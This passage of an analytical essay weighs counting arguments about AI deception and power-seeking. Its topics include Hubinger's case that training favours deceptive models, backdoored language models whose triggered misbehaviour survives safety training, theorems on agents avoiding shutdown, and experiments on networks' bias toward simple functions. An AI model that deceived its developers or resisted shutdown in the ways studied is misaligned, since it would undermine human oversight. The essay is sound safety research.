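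This is a fair challenge to the claim that unwanted generalizations always dominate. But a coin is about as simple as a target in a game can be, and the CoinRun agents could not deceive anyone. The reviewer also accepted that the simplest way to generalize may not be the one people want.

Hubinger's tally also treats exact alignment as the only alternative to deception, a weakness he accepted when a commenter raised it. A model might instead have any of many goals that correlate closely with reward, without having a long-term plan. Such a model would not be exactly aligned, but it could be safe enough in practice. We therefore can't infer how likely deception is from the difference in bits between deceptive and exactly aligned models.

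### Applying the count to real networks

Turner challenged Hubinger's claim to have been counting parameters all along, asking how there could then be only one Jesus. Reordering the units in a layer of a network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged. A layer of ten units can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways, so millions of parameter settings can compute the same function. Hubinger answered that the talk had presented the argument at a very high level, and agreed that nobody understands the parameter space of networks well enough to do the count effectively. Instead, he uses whichever prior seems most realistic among those he can reason about.

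Belrose objected that these substitutes have little to do with neural networks. The Solomonoff prior covers programs of any length and running time, whereas deep learning adjusts the weights of one circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. Hubinger said one could easily restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. He also called the Solomonoff prior "clearly egregiously wrong" about networks in some respects, and said he had used it only to expose an error in the essay's reasoning. He compared a formalism to a proof checker, which can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions even if they are false.

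That defence answers the overfitting argument by showing that one can count possibilities consistently and still predict that networks will generalize. But consistency alone doesn't justify expecting deception. In the 30-bit example, short rules gained their advantage from bits that the program never used. Real networks might have something similar in weights that can vary without affecting the output, and researchers can test whether simple functions have more of this freedom. Counting parameters, as Hubinger proposes, is better than counting goals, but no such test has yet compared deceptive goals with honest ones in a large model, so Hubinger can't yet do the count.

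The reviewer doubted that counting contributes anything once the possibilities have different probabilities. Most lottery tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance, so we can infer that ours will probably lose. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong. Another commenter replied that we can still count if we multiply each number of possibilities by their relative probability. Belrose said that a calculation using the distribution from which developers actually draw a network's initial weights would be legitimate, but would not be a counting argument, because it would not assume that unknown possibilities are equally likely.

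This disagreement is partly about words. Counting is useful in the 20-state example, where dividing one count by another gives the odds of 733 to 1 and explains why an arbitrary pattern is unlikely. The choice between blue objects and circles does not depend on a count of patterns.

The argument resumed online in May 2026, when a sceptic compared counts of AI goals to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and pick a chord at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means:

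- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, it is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, it is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

The sceptic argued that describing future AI systems by their goals can distort the proportions of the possibilities, as a flat map can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A defender of counting answered that friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any description of the possibilities, unless it includes a lot of specific information. The defender's example was a gigantic language model with random weights. Some settings of the weights would make it superintelligent, but very few of those would also make it friendly.

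The sceptic replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. Predicting legs requires knowing how selection works, and so does predicting goals. This is a good reply to any confident forecast based on random weights. By the end, though, their views were close. The sceptic allowed that counting provides some evidence, and the defender thought that almost all the work is finding out how training changes the initial odds.

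### Short programs and fast ones

One reader of Hubinger's argument objected that a deceptive model also has to know exactly what its developers want to imitate an aligned one. If a model's knowledge of the world already includes a full description of what the developers want, an aligned model could refer to that description instead of storing another, and its objective would be much shorter than Hubinger supposes.

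Hubinger thinks it is difficult to pick out the right part of the description. For example, developers might want the model to obey a person's instructions, while it learns to obey whoever sits in a particular chair. In his view, a deceptive model does not need to store this reference in its weights, because it can work out what its developers want each time it runs and hold the answer in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input.

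But the shorter program takes longer to run. A model whose goal is to get gold coins has to reason that it should please its developers for now, then work out what would please them. An aligned model can skip at least the first step. A speed prior, which favours programs that need less computation, therefore disfavours deception. Byrnes accepts this as evidence against scheming, but says it might be infinitesimal.

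Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on a preference for speed, since they build larger models to benefit from extra computation. He supports this with an experiment on translation models of different sizes. The smallest models that could fit their training data almost perfectly did worst on new text, and larger ones did better. This is weak evidence about speed in particular, because a smaller network both runs faster and has fewer parameters to write down. The experiment therefore does not separate a preference for speed from a preference for short descriptions.

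A standard network also performs a fixed number of steps for each output, so finishing a computation early has no benefit. The network's size limits how much it can compute, and Hubinger himself describes speed as more of a hard cap than a preference. Belrose and Pope argue that the cap matters because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement.

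Their point is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because each written step allows more computation. Hubinger suggests that training such a model to keep its reasoning short could discourage deception on easy problems, where a direct answer takes less work. He thinks deception might still be easiest on hard problems that require long reasoning anyway.

Hubinger also cites experiments in which he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Some of the models wrote out deceptive reasoning first. Later safety training removed the misbehaviour from small models but not from large ones, which Hubinger considers strong evidence that training won't simply eliminate deceptive reasoning as wasted computation. Turner replied that the researchers had trained the deception in directly, so the results are little evidence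 about deception that a model develops as a means to some other goal. The experiments suggest that the extra computation deception requires is not enough to make safety training remove it from a large model that already has it, but they do not test whether ordinary training would produce it.

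## How the description of goals changes the count

Hubinger's switch from functions to programs changed which rule looked likely because it changed what got equal weight. The power-seeking theorems depend on a similar choice, since people can describe the same set of goals in many ways. "Most reward functions" has a definite meaning only once we choose one of these descriptions, and it is unclear whether any is right.

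### The cube factory

Treating all goals as equally likely, as the principle of indifference suggests, runs into the same difficulty as picking a chord at random. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a cube factory shows the difficulty more simply. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and we know nothing else about them. If every side length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has sides of half a foot or less is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of at most 1/4 square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if every face area is equally likely and 1/8 if every volume is equally likely. We are equally ignorant in all three cases, so our ignorance gives us no reason to choose one answer over the others.

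### Six counts of one choice

The same thing happens at Start in the six-state environment. The table assumes a patient agent, for which only the long-run average reward matters.

| What differs from goal to goal | Share that favours going on |
|---|---|
| A separate reward for each of the four end states | 3/4 |
| The same, with Shutdown split into three states | 1/2 |
| The same, with Shutdown split into nine states | 1/4 |
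| One weight *w* on running, uniform between −1 and 1 | 1/2 |
| That weight, plus a separate reward for each of the four end states | 5/8 |
| The optimal policy, with each of the six counted once | 1/2 |

In the first row, the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, called the marginal distribution. The shape of this distribution doesn't matter, because each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

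The next two rows are a small version of Thorstad's Dreamland. Suppose the agent can choose the colour of its standby light when it shuts down. If each colour has its own reward, three colours make shutdown three of the six end states, and nine colours make it nine of twelve. Shutdown's share rises this way only if the agent can choose the colour. If one of three colours comes on at random, shutting down is worth the average of their rewards, and the result depends on the marginal distribution. With uniform rewards, the share of goals that favour shutdown falls from 25 to about 17 per cent. With an exponential distribution, in which most rewards are small and a few are large, it is about 26 per cent.

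In the fourth row, the agent receives *w* at every step while it is running and nothing after shutdown. It keeps running if *w* is positive, which happens half the time. This fraction depends entirely on the marginal distribution of *w*, and drawing *w* uniformly between −1 and 3 would make it 3/4. The fifth row adds rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for the four end states, and the result lies between those of the two simpler descriptions.

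We can therefore change the values of the rewards almost at will without changing the figure of 3/4, provided the four end states remain exchangeable, meaning that swapping their rewards leaves every probability the same. The figure changes if we treat something other than these four end states as exchangeable.

Thorstad adds crimes to his example of the old woman to show how odd the results can be. If a person values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, a crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 permutations of these values. A longer list of crimes would raise that proportion without making the person much more likely to commit one.

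### Who decides what counts as a state

Turner used to think that such results depended on subjective choices in modelling a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), but argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that they do not. A policy network receives observations in one format, such as the screens of a game, and outputs actions in another. If the next screen depends only on the present screen and the action, these formats and the rules of the game determine the states. To say that being caught by a ghost in Pac-Man is really an enormous number of different states is to make a claim about the format, which is false for the ordinary game. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

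This is a good answer to the worry that anyone can invent states, because once we know how an agent receives its observations, we can check how many ways of being shut down it could tell apart. But this does not show that goals assign unrelated rewards to all the states an agent can tell apart. If an engineer put a nine-colour standby light in view of a robot's camera, the robot could tell apart nine ways of being shut down, but few people would expect the light to make it more willing to shut down.

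Turner also quotes an objection about a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and all its states give the agent equal power. Turner's reply applies here too, since an agent may or may not observe the blog. But an agent that remembers its past keeps a similar record, and its goals could depend on that record.

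### Many reward functions for one behaviour

The last row of the table gives 1/2 because it counts each optimal policy once, even though some are optimal for more goals than others. There are 24 ways to rank the four end states. Each of the three policies that go on is optimal under six of these rankings. Each of the three that shut down is optimal under only two, because the ranking must put Shutdown first and the policy's choice at Junction second. Counting rankings therefore gives 18 out of 24 for going on, instead of 3 out of 6.

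With numerical rewards, every policy that is optimal for some reward function is optimal for infinitely many. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a larger family of harmless changes in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. Over a whole route these additions cancel out, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does.

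For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at Junction and 0 everywhere else. Moving from Start to Junction then adds 4.5 to the reward, and the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The two changes cancel, so the agent has no more reason than before to avoid shutting down.

Joar Skalse and colleagues later catalogued such changes and worked out which ones each kind of data about an agent could reveal. For instance, if an action has several possible results, moving reward from one result to another doesn't affect any decision as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

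A count of reward functions therefore weights each behaviour by how many functions lead to it. To remove the duplicates, we would first have to decide what a duplicate is. If two goals are the same whenever they lead to the same route from Start, three of the four kinds of goal lead the agent to go on. If they must also lead to the same choice at Junction, three of the six kinds do. It is also unclear whether we should remove duplicates, because functions with the same optimal policies can have different effects in training. For example, designers use shaping to speed up learning, so it can change which policy an agent has when training stops early.

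### Goals about histories

Some policies are not uniquely optimal under any reward function over states. Turner and colleagues give the example of two states, where the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. Alternating between them is never uniquely optimal, because staying in the better state earns at least as much.

If goals can concern whole histories, including the agent's own actions, then every deterministic policy, however pointless, is optimal for some goal. For any such policy, we can define a goal that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The policy is then certain to earn 1, the highest possible value. So unless the goals are restricted, we can't predict anything about what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximizes one of them.

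In an online post, Turner examined how this affects power-seeking, using the example of an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later moves change nothing. The following table applies the idea to a four-pixel image and an agent that makes three moves.

| Each goal gives a separate value to every | Number of possibilities | Dying is best in |
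|---|---|---|
| Final image, marked alive or dead | 9 | 1 case in 9 |
| Sequence of images | 49 | 1 case in 49 |
| Sequence of images and moves | 64 | 1 case in 4 |

Dying leads to only one final image and one sequence of images, whereas a living agent can produce many more sequences than final images, so the tendency to survive is strongest in the middle row. The bottom row also distinguishes the moves an agent makes after it dies, even though they have no effect. Each of the four first moves then leads to 16 histories, so dying is as likely to be best as any other first move.

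Turner concluded that the tendency is very strong for goals about sequences of observations, moderate for goals about states, and absent for goals about observations and actions together. In 2023 he still considered the mathematics correct but thought it had no practical relevance to alignment, mainly because the post treated reward functions as an agent's goals.

The level of detail in how outcomes are described can determine whether a choice could ever be uniquely best. Gallow imagines that Sia, his agent with random desires, can either bring about any outcome for certain or take an uncertain action that might lead to any of them. If Sia cares only about outcomes, no desires make the uncertain action better than all the others, because Sia can always choose the outcome it likes most. If the description of an outcome also includes how Sia brought it about, Sia might prefer not to know what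 is coming. With three certain actions and one uncertain one, Gallow's random desires then make the uncertain action best at least an eighth of the time.

### Goals about features

Designers rarely choose a reward for each state separately. Pac-Man's score depends on the dots the player eats, and a program that plays football might get points for touchdowns. In another post, Turner considered rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, and permuted the feature weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

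In one of his examples, going left leads to two end states that both contain a triangle, while going right leads to three end states that contain only circles and stars. If the five end states are exchangeable, going right is best three times in five. If only the shape matters and the three shapes are exchangeable, going right is best two times in three, so describing goals by features increases the majority for going right. But if the only feature is whether the agent is alive, goals split evenly between survival and death, although counting states might give survival a majority of 1,000 to 1.

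With other features, there may be no guarantee. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, and going left ends at (−1, −1) while going right ends at (1, 1). An agent with two negative weights goes left, even if we swap the weights. The theorems apply only if the permutations that turn goals favouring one option into goals favouring the other produce goals that a designer could plausibly specify.

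Turner thought this condition would often hold in practice. For example, he considered an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and is rewarded for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and has no reason to avoid losing. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource, and Turner expected it to stay in the game to do so. With three resources, and weights that are independently positive or negative with equal probability, the chance that at least one is positive is seven in eight. Designers would normally make the weights positive, so the real probability is probably higher.

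This is better evidence about StarCraft agents than a count of all possible reward functions, because it uses the kinds of reward that people write. But it relies mostly on knowing that designers reward agents for collecting things and that an agent has to stay in the game to collect them, and only a little on symmetry. The same approach would give a different answer if designers gave a large weight to accepting shutdown.

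### Defending a count of goals

Turner and colleagues can reply that their result does not depend on a uniform distribution, because it holds in every orbit. Turner compares this to a game of Minesweeper in which, for every square, either that square or its mirror image hides a mine. Whatever method a player uses to pick squares, either the method or its mirror image hits a mine at least half the time. This rules out a family of goals that contains every permutation of its members but mostly favours shutdown. But it does not determine which of two mirror-image methods a player will use, and it depends on where someone has chosen to put the squares and the mirror. With nine standby lights, for example, goals that favour shutdown are the majority in every orbit where the rewards differ.

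Turner also considered a prior that favours reward functions with short programs. Given a program for a reward function that favours shutdown, we can write a slightly longer one that computes the same function and then swaps the rewards of two states. If the extra instructions take *c* bits, functions that favour avoiding shutdown have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the total weight of functions that favour shutdown. With *c* = 15, the guaranteed ratio is only about 1 to 33,000. Turner expected the actual ratio to be much larger, since there are many other ways to write a reward function that favours staying on. That may well be true, but the theorem no longer guarantees a majority. In the six-state environment, the swap also works in reverse, so goals that favour shutdown get a similar guarantee.

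Another defence uses symmetry to represent ignorance, as Tarsney does in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. But he still needs a list of outcomes to apply the symmetry to. If we are equally ignorant about Shutdown, A, B and C, shutting down is best a quarter of the time, but if we split shutdown into three outcomes by the colour of the standby light and are equally ignorant about all six, it is best half the time. We cannot be ignorant in both ways at once. An agent that can choose the colour values shutdown as highly as the best of the three colours, so if the six outcomes are symmetric, shutdown will tend to be worth more than A, B or C.

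Gallow spreads probability evenly because of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence is compatible with any final goal. He reasons that if intelligence does not favour any goal, our probabilities should not either. When readers objected online, Gallow said that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and was trying to be charitable to Bostrom's argument. This is a fair way to test that argument, but the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable they are.

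### Huemer's rule

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer offers his rule as a partial solution to such paradoxes. The rule applies indifference only to whatever explains everything else. If the cube factory has a saw that sets the side length, the side explains the area and the volume, so we should treat side lengths as equally likely. If it pours a measured amount of metal into each mould, the volume explains the side and the area, so we should treat volumes as equally likely.

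The rule also avoids the failure to learn that follows from giving every function equal weight. Schwarz illustrates this with ravens. If every way of colouring the unseen ravens black or white has equal weight, the probability that all of them are black is less than one in 10²⁷⁰. If instead each raven has the same unknown chance of being black, and every value of that chance has equal weight, then after 99 black ravens the next is black with probability 100/101. Since the chance explains the colours, Huemer's rule favours the second weighting, which lets us learn.

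A goal may explain an AI system's actions, but the network's weights explain any goal it has, and the training data, algorithm and random numbers used in training explain the weights. Huemer's rule is therefore a reason not to count goals, even if trained networks have them.

The philosopher Climenhaga separates two easily confused tasks, identifying which probabilities are basic and finding their values. The basic probabilities determine the others, much as an object's mass and the strength of gravity determine its weight. Indifference is one traditional method for finding the values of basic probabilities, but we don't need it for the random numbers used in training, because engineers choose their distribution.

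### The distribution of initial weights

Training a network from scratch starts with random weights, often drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread depends on the width of each layer. This is a real random process with known chances. Under what philosophers call the Principal Principle, our confidence should match those chances. Someone who follows this principle here need not assign equal probabilities to goals. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) shows that an argument for deriving the Principle of Indifference from the Principal Principle depends on a false condition.

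The cube paradox does not arise for a known random process. If a saw cuts cubes with side lengths distributed uniformly between zero and one foot, the probability that a cube has sides of at most half a foot is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 if we describe the same cubes as having faces of at most a quarter of a square foot. Similarly, rewriting a network's weights in other coordinates leaves the probability of each initial policy unchanged, as long as we convert the distribution too. Plain volume in parameter space does depend on the coordinates, because regions with equal volumes in one set of coordinates can have unequal volumes in another.

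Such a distribution determines the count for the toy controllers from the six-state environment. The controller that stores a number for each action goes on from Start half the time, while the one that stores a number for each end state does so three quarters of the time. Both figures are correct because they describe different controllers. Counting reward functions gives the right answer for a controller that stores a separate random value for each end state, but nobody has shown that trained networks resemble one.

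The distribution of initial weights is therefore a better-founded measure than any count of goals, but it has three important limits. First, it describes networks before training, so we would also need to know how training would change each of them. Second, it leaves out the designers' choices of data and reward, which are not random draws from any known distribution. Third, reinforcement learning for a language model starts from a network that developers have already trained. Its starting weights are determined before reinforcement learning begins, so the remaining randomness comes mostly from which tasks the model gets and which answers it happens to try.

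### Testing the counts

Experiments could test whether any count of goals predicts what training produces. Researchers could train several hundred small networks in the six-state environment, each from different random weights, on episodes that begin at Junction. They could then place the networks at Start and record how many go on when there are one, three and nine colours of standby light. If training works like an independent draw of rewards for end states, the share that go on should fall from 3/4 to 1/2 to 1/4. If the networks instead learn something closer to a single attitude towards running, the number of colours should make little difference.

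The result might not carry over to large models, which have learned from human writing that different ways of being switched off are much alike. With these models, researchers could vary the number of shutdown options and their descriptions separately to see which affects the model's choices.

Claims about designers need different evidence. One would have to collect reward functions that people have written for real tasks, including faulty ones, and work out how often the best policy for each one avoids shutdown. This would record the mistakes people make instead of assuming that those mistakes resemble random swaps of reward.

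## How strongly neural networks favour simple functions

If the distribution of initial weights is the right measure to start from, the next question is how unevenly it spreads probability across functions. For small networks, researchers can measure this directly by drawing the weights at random many times, without any training, and recording which function each draw produces.

### Ten billion random networks

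Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a network that has seven binary inputs, one binary output, and two layers of 40 units in between. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU).

Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 binary outputs. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. Even in the largest sample, of 10^10 random weight settings, the chance of seeing the same function twice would be about 10^−19.

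In the experiment, some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from the most to the least frequent, the function at rank r had a probability close to

P(r) = 1/(r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89r).

Under this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1 per cent, more than 10^36 times what it would have if all functions were equally likely. The million most common functions, a negligible fraction of the total, together have about 16 per cent of the probability. The curve hardly changed when the researchers drew the network's weights from bell-shaped or flat distributions with different spreads.

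The formula implies that probabilities vary over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation. A function has to appear in the sample before anyone can estimate its frequency, so 10^10 draws provide little information about functions with probabilities below 10^−10. The observed probabilities span about eight orders of magnitude, which is enough to rule out all functions being equally likely.

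### Why the common functions have short descriptions

The frequent functions were also simple ones. A result from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly one can describe things, predicts this:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of f's descriptive complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f).

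The bound follows from a coding argument. Suppose a fraction P of all weight settings produces f. Anyone who knows the network's design could list all the functions by probability and give the common ones short code words, as compression software does with common letters. The code word for f needs about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function that comes up once in a thousand settings needs about ten bits. The code word and the design together describe f completely, so if the design is easy to describe, a common function must have a short description.

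The argument assumes that the map from weights to functions is much simpler than the functions, that many weight settings give the same function, and that the weights come from a uniform or similarly simple distribution. It implies that any common function must be simple, though some simple functions may still be rare. The bound describes the form a strong bias would take but doesn't show that a network has any bias.

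The exact measure of descriptive complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the function's outputs. No algorithm can compute it for every string, because there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program would eventually finish and print the right answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts how many new patterns appear as the 128 outputs are read from left to right. An alternating list scores low and a patternless one scores high. This measure can miss structure, and it gives the binary digits of π a high score even though a short program prints them. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

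The theory is less well supported for such a small network. Mathematicians have proved the bound only for true Kolmogorov complexity and for sufficiently complex functions, and a description of the network is not short compared with a list of 128 bits. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, acknowledge that nobody fully understands why the bound works so well in small systems.

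### A bias one can prove

That paper also proves that a very simple network, a perceptron without a threshold, has a bias. This network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. If it has n binary inputs, and each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of its size and of the other weights' signs, then the number of input combinations that give a 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

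Two inputs are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the weights have sizes 1 and 2. The perceptron outputs 1 for three of the four input combinations if both weights are positive, two if only the first is negative, one if only the second is negative, and none if both are negative. The four choices of sign are equally likely and each gives a different count, so all four counts are equally likely. Mingard and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of inputs.

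With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1 in 128. The seven functions that output 1 for exactly one combination have a combined probability of 1 in 128. Far more functions output 1 for about half the combinations, so each of those has a much lower probability on average. Adding a threshold strengthens the preference for functions that give mostly the same output, and adding ReLU layers does the same in very wide networks.

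An agent that chooses between two actions in this way would be much more likely than a random table to take the same action almost everywhere. But a rule can be simple without favouring one output. For example, "copy the first input" is one of the simplest rules, and it outputs 1 exactly half the time.

### Turning the bias down

A preference for simple functions could explain why networks generalize, but the two might merely occur together. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this by weakening the preference in a ten-layer network, again with seven binary inputs, to see whether generalization got worse.

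The networks used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In such a network, small differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer when σ, the spread of the initial weights, is small, and grow when σ is large. In the second case, which physicists call the chaotic regime, two nearly identical inputs can end up with unrelated outputs. The researchers chose tanh because changing σ in a ReLU network has much less effect on the bias toward simple functions.

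Networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 were trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. The σ = 1 networks did well on simple target functions. The chaotic σ = 8 networks did much worse on these, though they had the same architecture. Both did badly on very complex targets.

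The σ = 8 networks failed even though they too preferred simple functions. The simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times more likely than average. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions can be more likely in total even when each one is much less likely than a simple one. The table shows relative weights for two strengths of preference.

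| Complexity K in bits | Number of functions | Total weight if each has 2^−K | Total weight if each has 2^−0.8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^6 | 1 | 16 |
| 70 | about 10^21 | 1 | about 16,000 |
| 120 | about 10^36 | 1 | about 17 million |

In the third column, the preference for simple functions exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity rises, so a random network is as likely to be simple as complex. Mingard and colleagues measured nearly this pattern at σ = 1. In the last column, each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one, but there are so many more complex functions that a random network is more likely to be complex. The σ = 8 networks behaved this way. With 100 training examples, the researchers found no solutions with a complexity above about 70 at σ = 1 and none below about 70 at σ = 8, in samples of 10,000.

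### Combining the prior with the data

Mingard and colleagues describe the result of training with Bayes' rule. The prior P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f. The likelihood is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. For a function that fits the training set S, the posterior is

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior weight of all the functions that fit. As in the example with 20 states, the data eliminate functions but leave the ratios among the survivors unchanged.

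P(S) is also the chance that a random weight setting fits all the training data. If all functions were equally likely, this chance would be 2^−64 for 64 examples. If the target function has a prior probability of 1 per cent, at least one random network in a hundred fits. This is why *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that guessing weights at random can need few tries when the target is simple.

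The prior and the likelihood give a testable prediction. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits all m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is about 1 in 850. For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied it by that level's measured prior weight. They compared the prediction with 1,000 networks trained from different starting points and training sets. The prediction captured the main trends for simple and complex targets, for different amounts of data, and for both values of σ. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

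This is good evidence that the prior matters, because the researchers changed it while keeping the architecture and the data fixed. σ also sets where training starts, so the experiment alone doesn't completely isolate the prior's effect. But the prediction was based only on the prior and the data, and it was still about right. Whether gradient descent picks functions in proportion to their prior weight in larger networks is a separate question.

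Tests on images gave similar results. The researchers trained networks to perfect accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Networks with a larger σ or more layers, which put them further into the chaotic regime, made more errors on new images. When the researchers scrambled a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the simplicity-biased networks shrank. They could not calculate the likelihood for systems this large, so these results only resemble those of the smaller experiment. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training algorithm adds.

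### Design decides how strong the bias is

Not all neural networks favour simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave untrained networks random weights and plotted their outputs over a grid of inputs. They measured complexity by how rapidly the output varies across the grid, what order of polynomial is needed to describe it, and how poorly it compresses.

Virtually all ReLU networks produced simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, kept the functions simple at any depth. Both are standard in modern networks. Multiplying internal signals by one another, as the attention mechanism in language models does,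 made the functions more complex. The number of units per layer made no difference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. Before training, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new inputs. This is evidence against the claim that gradient descent explains generalization by itself, because the training method was the same and only the design no longer favoured simple functions.

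A preference for complexity can also help. In one task, a network had to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by M fell in the lower half of the range. Smaller values of M make the answer change more rapidly. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but succeeded on new examples only for M = 10. Some networks with other units solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of their signals. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise finds that the bias toward simplicity depends above all on the type of unit, and that it helps on average but not on every task.

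A network's inductive biases depend on its initial weights as well as its architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) discusses experiments in which researchers trained the initial weights themselves and found that one architecture could then have very different inductive biases.

### Transformers

Modern language models are transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with new random weights each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the type of unit had much the same effect as in the simpler networks. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites studies in which transformers favoured simple functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older kind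 of sequence network, and learned simple functions first. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a recent finding that this bias can make transformers fail to learn the true rule from some specially constructed noisy data sets.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a version of the bias for transformers that read strings of N bits. They define a string's sensitivity as the number of single bits that would change the output if flipped. Three functions show the range:

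- Parity reports whether the number of ones is even. Any flip changes the answer, so every string has sensitivity N.
- First copies the first bit, so every string has sensitivity 1.
- Majority reports whether there are more ones than zeros. Most strings have sensitivity 0, since one flip matters only when the vote is close.

They show that a transformer with L layers and D numbers per position, given random weights, almost surely computes a function with at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity 0, once the input length N is large enough. A function picked uniformly at random has only one such string on average. Parity and First have none, so for long enough inputs the weights that compute them occupy zero volume.

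The theorem holds only for long enough inputs. For the smallest GPT-2, with D = 768 and L = 12, the exponent is about 27. The guaranteed number of strings would then exceed the total number of possible strings until N passes 200, so the theorem cannot apply to inputs shorter than that, and it may start to apply only at far greater lengths. In experiments with 500 random transformers for each of four ways of drawing the weights, most strings of 100 bits had a sensitivity at or near zero. Trained transformers learned First and Majority at moderate lengths but did not learn Parity.

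### Simple for whom, and simple for what

Parity can be described in one short sentence and First in an even shorter one, so the bias measured in these experiments is not simply a preference for short descriptions. An agent that reads its situation as a long string of bits, one of which is a request to shut down, needs a function like First to obey the request. People would call that function simple, but it becomes vanishingly rare among random transformers as the string gets longer.

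Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, gives a geometric example. An endless sawtooth wave, made of straight rising and falling lines, has a short formula. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer also produces straight lines, with at most one bend per hidden unit. If the weights are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the bends cluster near zero. For 100 hidden units, Holmes's formula gives an average of 1.6 bends between 10 and 20, where a sawtooth with a bend every half unit needs about 20. A different distribution of weights changes where the bends fall, so what counts as simple depends on the initial weights too.

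The simplest function is also not necessarily the one people want. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with a coloured band beside each one. In training, both the digit and the colour predicted the answer. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, and those with an intermediate bias were best at reading the digit. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems because they often depend on superficial features that happen to work in training. A proxy that is easier to compute than the real objective can have more prior weight than the objective.

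### What becomes of the permutation argument

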